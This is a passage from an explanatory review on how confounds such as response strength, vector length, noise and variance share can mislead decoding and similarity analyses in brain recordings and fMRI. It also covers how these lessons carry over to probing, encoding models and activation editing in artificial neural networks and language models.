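In *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity*, Bohn, Hacker and colleagues (2025) looked for a corrected signal further along, in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex and the hippocampus in two monkeys. Repetition lowered average firing by 7.6% in the inferotemporal cortex and 4.6% in the hippocampus. But the correlation between firing and memorability was much weaker in the hippocampus, at 0.20 for new images and about zero for repeated ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 in the inferotemporal cortex. Overall response strength in the hippocampus is therefore a much cleaner signal of familiarity.

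They also tested whether a linear decoder could extract such a signal from the inferotemporal cortex. The weights that best matched the monkeys' behaviour were about 95 degrees from those that detect memorability. The two sets were therefore nearly perpendicular, and the decoder made almost no use of memorability. Memorable images can still produce a larger memory signal under this scheme, because a 10% drop removes 10 spikes from a response of 100 but only 5 from a response of 50.

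A simpler mechanism, in which hippocampal neurons respond only to inputs above a high threshold, didn't work. Removing the effect of memorability required a threshold that cut off 93% of each neuron's range, which destroyed nearly all the information about familiarity. Familiarity signals also appeared in the two areas at about the same time. These findings fit the idea that something between the areas corrects for memorability, but the researchers did not test this by disrupting the pathway.

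### What pattern decoders pick up in brain scans

In human studies, researchers more often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The traditional analysis compares average activation between conditions. Multivoxel pattern analysis instead trains a classifier on many voxels at once, so it is the counterpart of a probe. *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* explains that this method can detect a change in the pattern of activity even when the average stays the same, as when activity changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

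But a classifier can also succeed when only the overall response level changes. For example, it can separate the response vectors (1, 3) and (2, 4), which differ only in their mean, so above-chance accuracy doesn't show that the conditions have different patterns. Subtracting each vector's mean removes the difference in this example, since both vectors become (−1, 1).

Subtracting the mean across voxels doesn't fully remove differences in response strength if some voxels react more strongly than others. Suppose attention drives three voxels in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, producing (1, 2, 3) when attention is low and (2, 4, 6) when it is high. After subtraction, the vectors are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2), which a classifier can still tell apart. A researcher might conclude that the region has a complex distributed code, although only one quantity changed. Davis and colleagues raised this kind of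 problem in 2014. According to Discover Magazine's summary, their point was that pattern analysis is sensitive to spatial differences in the response to a stimulus.

*Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* notes that classifiers can also use differences in noise. If people move more in one condition, their voxel responses may vary more even though the average stays the same. A nonlinear classifier can detect this difference, but by the equal-means theorem, a linear classifier trained on enough data would not.

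A stronger response can also improve decoding without changing the code, because the same amount of noise is then smaller relative to the signal. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* reports that earlier studies found memorable images easier to decode from human brain activity, and this effect may be one reason.

Hebart and Baker (2017) trace some of the confusion to the two purposes of decoding. Researchers who want to predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease, can use any difference that improves accuracy. Those who want to understand what a brain region encodes also need to know where that accuracy comes from.

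### Confounds that survive when the sign is lost

*Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) explains why some confounds disappear from the traditional analysis but not from pattern analysis. Suppose people follow rule A in some trials and rule B in others, and a brain region is more active when they respond slowly. Half the participants find rule A harder, so they respond more slowly when following it, and the other half find rule B harder. The difference in activation between the rules might then be 2 for the first half and −2 for the second, which the traditional analysis averages to zero. A classifier trained separately on each person can use a difference in either direction, so its accuracy might be 70% for everyone, and 70% on average, even if the region doesn't encode the rules.

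Decoding accuracy has no sign, so opposite effects in different participants can't cancel. According to *What's in a pattern?*, most group studies that use pattern analysis discard the sign this way. In Todd and colleagues' fMRI data, a standard pattern analysis seemed to detect the task rules in prefrontal cortex, while the traditional analysis found nothing. The pattern result disappeared when they used linear regression to remove the effect of response time.

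Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* that response time had a negligible effect on rule decoding in their data, whichever of two methods they used to remove it. They accept that pattern analysis is less specific because it is more sensitive, but don't consider this a reason to return to a less sensitive method. So the confound can arise, but it doesn't explain every positive result. Todd and colleagues also limited their objection to claims that a region represents something. In a passage quoted by Discover Magazine, they don't object to the claim that activity in a region predicts behaviour.

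### Distances that keep or discard strength

Researchers can also compare responses without training a classifier. In representational similarity analysis, they measure the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli and compare the resulting table of distances with one from another brain area or an artificial network. The distance measure they choose determines whether differences in response strength affect the comparison.

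Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two vectors and includes strength. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_{\cos}(x,y)=1-\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine distance does not depend on the length of either vector. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each vector's own mean, so it also does not change when the same number is added to every entry of a vector. The table compares (1, 2, 3) with three other vectors.

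| Compared with (1, 2, 3) | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6): every entry doubled | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4, 5): 2 added to every entry | 3.46 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1): order reversed | 2.83 | 0.29 | 2 |

By Euclidean distance, the doubled vector is the furthest away and the reversed one is the closest. Correlation distance gives the opposite result. Jaegle and colleagues point out that similarity studies of the inferotemporal cortex typically rescale all response vectors to the same length because they assume length is irrelevant. Studies that do this cannot detect the effect of memorability on length.

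In language models, the type of normalization gives a principled way to choose a distance measure. Apart from the learned scales and the small constant ε, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors after RMSNorm is 2d times their cosine distance, where d is the number of entries. After LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, it is 2d times their correlation distance. These two distances therefore measure differences in what the next module receives, while Euclidean distance on the raw residual stream also reflects vector length, which affects later updates.

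### Encoding and decoding models

Probes and pattern classifiers are decoding models, which predict a variable from activity, whereas encoding models predict activity from the variable. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend that researchers studying artificial networks use both, as neuroscientists do. Suppose one unit out of 100 copies a variable exactly, and the other 99 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A decoding model predicts the variable perfectly, but an encoding model explains only 1% of the variance in the activity. The reverse predictivity measure that Kutluozen and colleagues applied to vision networks is an encoding model.

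An encoding model is more useful than a decoder for deciding which of two descriptions fits a system better. If sounds and grammatical categories can be decoded equally well from a brain area, but sounds predict its activity better, the area is probably more involved in processing sounds than grammar. The comparison is unfair if one set of features is much more detailed than the other. A list of every letter in a sentence would predict activity better than a few grammatical labels, without explaining much.

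Linear encoding models miss the same magnitude codes that linear probes miss. To detect these codes, a researcher has to predict the squared activations or the vector length rather than the raw activations.

Ivanova and colleagues also discuss why decodable information may be unused. Neuroscientists call one version of the problem "decoding from the retina". Later brain areas can only extract information about an image that is already in the eye's signals, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. An earlier study they cite, by Ravichander and colleagues, showed that probes on artificial networks can even recover a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

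Restricting the probe to linear functions is a common remedy. But neurons in the brain, like most layers of a network, combine their inputs nonlinearly, so the next stage may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

Editing the activity is a better way to test whether a model uses information, but it also has limits. If researchers remove part-of-speech information from an early layer, a language model may perform worse even if it doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later. The edit shows that the model depends on the information, but not which layer uses it.

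### Unequal shares of variance

An encoding model measures how much of the activity a variable explains, which is easily mistaken for how much the variable matters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several independent features at once, so that each mattered equally to the task. In the simplest case, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature was the value of one entry, and a hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

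The network learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. The first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. A researcher might conclude from that plot that the network only copies an input. The easy feature's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving.

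Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and it may represent intermediate steps rather than the final answer. When they trained on the hard feature first and also counted all the variance explained by that feature's four input entries, the gap vanished.

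Features that were present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a yes-or-no feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and moves the activation vector by a distance D, it contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. If D is the same for both features, the common one would contribute about 2.8 times as much variance as the rare one.

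The direction of the bias varies. Convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects gave the largest share to colour, the easiest feature. ResNets, vision networks in which layers add to a running sum, favoured shape even though it was the slowest feature to learn. In the simple networks, combining dropout (randomly switching off units during training) with the Adam optimiser gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end.

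These results matter for any method that gives more weight to larger variance. Two networks that compute the same features can look different in a similarity analysis because they learned the features in a different order. A sparse autoencoder may leave out a feature that accounts for little of the variance, even if the network depends on it heavily. It might leave out the inner layers of an onion code for the same reason.

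### Which checks carry over to artificial networks

The contrast experiment is a good model for testing vector length in a network. Researchers would vary something else that changes length, such as a token's position in the prompt, independently of the concept. If a probe's mistakes follow position, it isn't measuring the concept alone. Researchers could also make the probe's direction perpendicular to the effect of position, as Mehrpour and colleagues did for contrast. A probe that receives only the vector's length serves the same purpose as a decoder of total activity. Summing the entries of a residual stream vector would be a poor way to measure its strength, because positive and negative entries cancel.

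Averaging probe accuracy across models or datasets also loses the sign of an effect. If true statements are longer than false ones in one dataset and shorter in another, separate probes can exploit length in both. A single probe that learned to use length in the first dataset would score below chance on the second. This check works within one model, but not between models trained separately, because the same concept may have a different direction in each. The nearest equivalents to the response-time confound are properties such as prompt length, word frequency and difficulty.

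Other precautions, such as lining up images from different sessions, are specific to biological recordings. Running an artificial network again on the same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so there is no measurement noise to make strong responses look more informative. But variation between inputs can still be misleading.

The largest difference between studying brains and studying artificial networks is that researchers can edit a network's activity precisely. They can rescale one vector at one layer, leave everything else alone and observe how the output changes. Nobody can reduce the firing of hundreds of recorded neurons by exactly 6% while keeping their pattern fixed, so the inferotemporal studies had to rely on how well each decoder predicted the monkeys' choices. A precise edit can still be hard to interpret, as in the language-model experiments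 that matched the size of each rotation and rescaling but let the changes build up over eight layers. It can also produce a vector that never occurs in normal use.
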